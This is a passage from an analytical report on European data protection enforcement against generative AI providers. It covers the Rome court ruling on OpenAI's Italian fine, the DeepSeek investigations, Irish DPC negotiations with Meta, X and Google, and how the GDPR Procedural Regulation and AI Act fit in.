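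The opinion gives each side some support. The EDPB explained paragraph 16 by saying that the infringement must have lasted for some time if the establishment is to change in the meantime. This does not fit OpenAI's failure to report the breach, an infringement that was complete almost eleven months before the DPC took over. But the part on new establishments refers to "every pending proceeding" with no exception for completed infringements, so the court's reading is closer to the text there.

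The Garante's own decision also shows how uncertain the distinction can be. It treated the lack of information as an infringement completed on the day of the launch when establishing its competence, but counted the four months until the ban when assessing how serious the same infringement was.

The task force had addressed this question in a footnote to its May 2024 report, writing that pending proceedings on infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature" "should be transferred" to the lead authority (quoted in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The court's rule also covers completed infringements. The Garante followed the footnote when it sent the accuracy charge to Dublin, but the footnote did not cover the rest of the case. Several task force members faced the same choice in 2024 and chose differently. A second Article 64 opinion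 could have settled the matter before the Garante spent most of the year completing a decision it had no power to issue.

### What happens to infringements from before February 2024

The court published its reasons on 28 May 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). A week later, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the law professor Theodore Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga argued that the court had taken the case away from the Garante without showing that the DPC could decide it. The DPC's role as lead authority depends on OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. Christakis and Monga fear that no authority can now punish the infringements from the launch period.

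The opinion would resolve this by having the new lead authority continue the pending case, but the EDPB cannot extend the GDPR. The text of the regulation supports Christakis and Monga, because Article 56 covers only cross-border processing, which by definition requires an establishment in the Union. OpenAI's deadline for reporting the breach expired on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI Ireland existed. The Garante weakened its own case when its decision called OpenAI's processing cross-border merely because it could affect people in several member states.

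Christakis and Monga also warn that other companies could copy the sequence, as PPC Land (2026) reports. A foreign company could launch a product without an EU establishment and wait for the national authorities to investigate. If it then set up a subsidiary in an EU country of its choice before any of them reached a final decision, all the cases would move to that country's authority.

The EDPB had anticipated such forum shopping. Under its opinion, a company must prove that its new establishment is real and lasting, and authorities should check this. These requirements exclude letterbox companies but don't stop a company from opening a genuine office when the timing suits it. OpenAI told the Garante that it had been working on its Irish subsidiary before the breach, and the court made no finding about its motives.

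Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide how far back Article 56 applies. The Rome judgment came from a single judge at first instance, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. Until a higher court rules, other national authorities have good reason to hand over their cases as soon as a company establishes itself elsewhere in the EU.

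OpenAI won on the fine and the campaign order, and its law firm, WSGR, announced that it had prevailed. But the court did not clear OpenAI of any charge. It considered only the first of the company's ten grounds of appeal. The other nine included objections to each finding and to the amount of the fine. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm nevertheless compares the practical effect for the Garante to a defeat on the merits.

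### The other investigations

Spain's authority and several German state authorities investigated ChatGPT in 2023. France's CNIL received at least five complaints. Poland's authority investigated a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik that ChatGPT had invented biographical details about him. OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer questions from many authorities within a very short time.

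By March 2026, none of these other investigations had led to a published final decision on the launch period, according to Christakis's Cross-Border Data Forum article, written shortly after the Rome judgment. He recalls that soon after the Italian fine, a representative of another authority told him its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published imminently, but it never was. He suspects that the move to the one-stop-shop absorbed or froze several of the cases.

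The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma did not name the authorities that sent their files to Ireland. The DPC also received the Garante's files on accuracy and on the validity of legitimate interest, and noyb's complaint from Austria. On 13 April 2023, the DPC had already contacted OpenAI about the data breach, and it received an answer two weeks later.

### What the pressure achieved without a fine

Christakis sums up the formal record as "one fine, zero survivors". He doubted the size of the fine from the start because it was close to the €20 million fine against Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass biometric surveillance. But he found the infringements hard to dispute.

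He also argues that the authorities achieved a good deal without a lasting fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks. He believes the European investigations and the task force helped push OpenAI and other AI companies to open offices in Europe, appoint data protection officers and publish privacy policies for European users. He thinks the companies would not have done any of this voluntarily.

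The Garante's decision supports part of this account. OpenAI confirmed at its hearing that non-users had no way to object to training until the Garante intervened, and the company began to consider age checks only after the Garante ordered them. But users could already opt out through OpenAI's support team when ChatGPT launched, and through an online form from February 2023. OpenAI had also drafted its first data protection assessment before the ban. If OpenAI was already working on the Irish subsidiary before the breach, the investigations cannot have prompted that plan, although they may have sped it up.

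The task force deserves little credit for the changes in Italy. The Garante set its nine conditions on 11 April 2023, two days before the EDPB created the task force, and it could enforce them because OpenAI wanted to end the ban. The fine came nineteen months later, and the only requirement it added was another information campaign, which OpenAI never had to run.

Canadian authorities did reach the merits. In May 2026 they found that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the outset, PPC Land reports. They applied Canadian law, so their finding does not determine whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR.

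## DeepSeek, Meta, X and Google under the wider remit

In January 2025, while OpenAI was still contesting its Italian fine, the authorities again faced a suddenly popular chatbot whose provider had no establishment in the EU, as they had in April 2023. On 30 January the Garante ordered the provider, the Chinese company DeepSeek, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 February the EDPB's members told one another what they were doing about DeepSeek nationally. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), they then agreed to extend the ChatGPT task force to AI enforcement and to coordinate on DeepSeek within it.

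The members also decided to create a separate quick response team for "urgent and sensitive matters", whether or not these involved AI. It was to coordinate the authorities without limiting their power to act, so it could not have stopped one of them from acting alone either. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, was to prepare a proposal with the secretariat and another member. In a press release the next day, the EDPB (2025) quoted her as expecting both groups to play a "crucial role".

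### The task force since February 2025

The extension turned out to be narrower than the minutes suggest. By May 2025, when the EDPB's *105th Plenary meeting* (2025) renewed the coordinator's term, the group was called the Generative AI Enforcement Taskforce. Generative AI covers only systems that produce text, images or other content, while "AI enforcement" could also include a bank's credit scoring or an employer's software for sorting job applications.

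*Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for 2025, describes the task force as a platform for authorities to exchange information on generative AI investigations into companies without an establishment in Europe, and to coordinate their public statements about AI enforcement. OpenAI, the company for which the EDPB founded the task force, no longer fits this description because it has had a European establishment since February 2024.

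The EDPB's current summary of mandates also omits one of the group's original tasks, listing the issues that need a common approach. It includes a public report on the group's work instead, alongside exchanging information and coordinating communication.

That report does not appear in the minutes of the EDPB's *106th Plenary meeting* (2025) in June 2025, or in those of the meetings in November and December 2025 and May and June 2026. These minutes also contain no joint position or case update from the task force. They mention the task force once, in December 2025, when the chair reminded members that it "still needed" a coordinator (EDPB, 2026). The members had renewed the coordinator's term seven months earlier.

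The EDPB removes confidential passages from its minutes, so the task force may have done useful work that was never made public. But much of the visible work on generative AI took place outside it. The Technology subgroup drafted the web scraping guidelines, as the EDPB (2025) minutes for November show. The Spanish authority presented its findings on third-party trackers in generative AI services directly to the plenary, according to the EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026). Authorities can also contact each other directly, and in 2025 they used the GDPR's voluntary assistance channel 4,200 times across all subjects.

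A shortage of volunteers probably explains part of the silence. In February 2026 the EDPB was also looking for coordinators for its Cooperation and Enforcement subgroups, and the secretariat would step in if nobody applied (EDPB, 2026). The Enforcement subgroup still had only one coordinator in June.

Even less is known about the quick response team. It is not on the list of mandates, and the proposal the chair was to bring to the plenary does not appear in any of these minutes.

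### DeepSeek and the national authorities

The Garante first wrote to DeepSeek's two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, on 28 January 2025. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), the Garante found that the app was gone, but the website still worked in Italy and people who had already registered could still use the service. DeepSeek was therefore serving people in the EU, so the GDPR applied.

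The Garante also objected to DeepSeek's privacy policy, which was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data. DeepSeek stored the data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of the GDPR's security rules.

Other authorities reacted within days:

| Authority | Date in 2025 | Early public step |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 29 January | Questions about the data of people in Ireland |
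| France | 30 January | Technical analysis and an announcement of questions |
| Luxembourg | 3 February | Warning to users |
| Netherlands | 3 February | Warning about data storage in China |
| Croatia | 3 February | Request for information, as reported that day |
| Greece | 6 February | Investigation |
| Poland | 7 February | Analysis and a call for "extreme caution" |
| Lithuania | 11 February | Warning to users |
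| Several German states | 14 February | Coordinated investigation |

Consumer organisations also filed complaints in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. Most of the authorities had already acted when the EDPB made the task force its forum on DeepSeek. Several of them had sent OpenAI the same questionnaire in the ChatGPT case, but Christakis and Raj record no joint questionnaire for DeepSeek. The coordinated action they describe in Europe was mostly among German states.

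The Greek authority obtained one concrete result when it got DeepSeek to appoint the required EU representative. Luxembourg's authority had warned that the lack of one made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights. The Greek authority issued an interim ruling on the matter on 21 May 2025, and a week later DeepSeek reported that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Authorities and users then had an address to write to, but DeepSeek still had no lead authority.

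On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China unlawfully, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must then review the report and decide what to do. Berlin coordinated the report with the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen. Apple and Google left the app in their German stores.

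Christakis considers this use of Article 16 risky because it asks Apple and Google to judge a complicated GDPR dispute, and different countries' authorities could send them conflicting notices. He also doubts the Berlin authority's legal argument, which relied on the GDPR's rules on transfers to countries outside the EU. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users in Europe is not making a "transfer". DeepSeek would still have to comply with the rest of the GDPR, and Christakis thinks the Garante was more precise in citing the security rules.

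His objection may not defeat Berlin's whole case. The authority said that DeepSeek sends data to Chinese processors, companies that handle the data on its behalf, and passing data to another company can count as a transfer. Either way, the Italian and German authorities relied on different provisions for much the same conduct. The task force's original mandate required it to identify issues of this kind, and the EDPB has published no common answer to this one.

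### Why South Korea got further

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it withdrew its app from Korean stores at the regulator's request, but existing users kept access.

The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without telling them or obtaining their consent. DeepSeek said it used the company for cloud services, security and interface improvements. The PIPC considered these transfers unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. By then it had appointed a local representative, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of training on their prompts. It also introduced age checks during the inspection. The app returned on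 28 April, about ten weeks after its withdrawal, and the PIPC planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference from Europe to the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement, its stronger means of holding the company to account, and DeepSeek's commercial interests. They add that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees and was facing many regulators at once. Having to satisfy only one authority in South Korea may have helped.

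But the number of regulators cannot fully explain this, because the Garante, acting alone, had won quick changes from OpenAI. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, while DeepSeek said it had no plans for Italy. Better coordination would have reduced duplicate work and given DeepSeek a single set of demands, but it could not have made the company want to stay in the European market.

In February 2025 DeepSeek added a section on European users to its privacy policy. The policy later listed legal bases and users' rights and disclosed that DeepSeek stores data in China. The December 2025 version still gave Europeans no specific way to refuse training on their prompts, which Koreans had been able to do since March. In January 2026 the Italian ban was still in force, the German proceedings continued, and the DPC had published nothing further about the questions it had asked a year earlier.

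### Companies with a lead authority

Meta, X and Google have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so the DPC handles their cross-border cases. It has dealt with much of their AI training through talks.

Meta planned to start training its AI models in the summer of 2024 on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. noyb complained to eleven national authorities, and on 14 June Meta agreed with the DPC to pause the plan. The DPC then requested Opinion 28/2024. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 after giving users more notice, making the objection form easier to use, and adding filters for the training data and the model's outputs. Hamburg's authority started an urgent procedure to halt the training in Germany but dropped it in favour of a joint European evaluation.

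The DPC was more forceful with X, which had been training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the DPC ended the case in September when X made that commitment permanent. The agreement did not settle whether the training had been lawful, and the DPC opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025. In February 2026 it opened another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people that users had created with Grok.

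Its inquiry into Google, opened in September 2024, is narrower. It concerns whether Google had to assess the risks to people's data before developing its language model PaLM 2, and whether it did so. The GDPR requires such an assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to raise problems before a product reaches the market. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the DPC's supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025 as a voluntary model, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the regulator influence product design.

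The latest example concerns AI agents, which can act for a user in other services, for instance by reading and answering email. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages the agents had accessed. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that these companies had committed not to. The DPC considers training on private communications unlawful, partly because the people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on sensitive data such as health information, and is still in talks with them.

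The companies made these commitments before training began, whereas the Garante fined OpenAI two years after ChatGPT's launch. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish the terms, so outsiders will find it hard to check compliance.

Talks of this kind also reduce the other authorities' formal influence, because they can formally object only to a draft decision. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, which it sees as progress in building consensus among authorities. In the AI cases, the lack of binding decisions may also reflect the DPC's preference for commitments, which produce no draft decision to dispute.

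Other authorities could have used the task force to follow and comment on these talks, but the EDPB describes the task force's exchanges as concerning companies without a European establishment. The plenary minutes do not give it a role in the Meta, X or Google cases. In its December statement, the DPC promises to cooperate with other European authorities but does not mention the task force.

### The GDPR Procedural Regulation

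Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, known as the Procedural Regulation, will set deadlines for cross-border cases from 2 April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and can take up to 12 more in complex cases. It will have 12 months under a simplified procedure for straightforward cases. The GDPR currently sets no overall time limit for a lead authority's investigation, which is one reason complaints such as Schrems's can remain pending for years.

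The regulation also involves the other authorities earlier. The lead authority must send them a summary of the key issues near the start of an investigation, and they can comment before it settles on a draft. The task force offered something similar for ChatGPT, but without deadlines or any duty to respond. For companies with a lead authority, the new, legally binding procedure will therefore do much of what a task force could.

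The new rules will not help with another company that, like DeepSeek, has no EU establishment, because they build on the one-stop-shop. The EDPB has assigned procedural questions about such companies to its Cooperation subgroup. The Cooperation and Enforcement subgroups are also preparing the authorities for the new rules.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's law on the safety and transparency of AI, avoids this problem for the most widely used models. The European Commission, through its AI Office, is the sole supervisor of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. It can also supervise a chatbot if the same company developed the chatbot and its underlying model. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them. This applies even to providers without an EU establishment, so the AI Office can deal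 with DeepSeek on behalf of the whole Union.

But the AI Office does not enforce the GDPR, which continues to apply alongside the AI Act. If a company trains a model on scraped web pages, the AI Office can check whether the company has published the required summary of its training data and has a policy for respecting copyright. The data protection authorities still decide whether the company was allowed to use the personal data on those pages.

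National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems under the Act. For certain high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, migration and the courts, member states must give this task to their data protection authority or to a body with similar independence. A data protection authority can therefore enforce both laws in some areas, but the Act gives it no such role for general-purpose models.

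The EDPB has only a marginal place in this structure. The AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives, has the European Data Protection Supervisor as an observer but not the EDPB. In May 2026 the EDPB was applying for observer status in the Board's subgroup on sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision (EDPB, 2026).

The EDPB has more influence over how the two laws fit together. One authority asked for clarity on this at the February 2025 meeting on DeepSeek. The EDPB and the Commission have since been writing joint guidelines, which the EDPB planned to publish in 2026. Three EDPB subgroups are responsible for them, and the task force is not involved.
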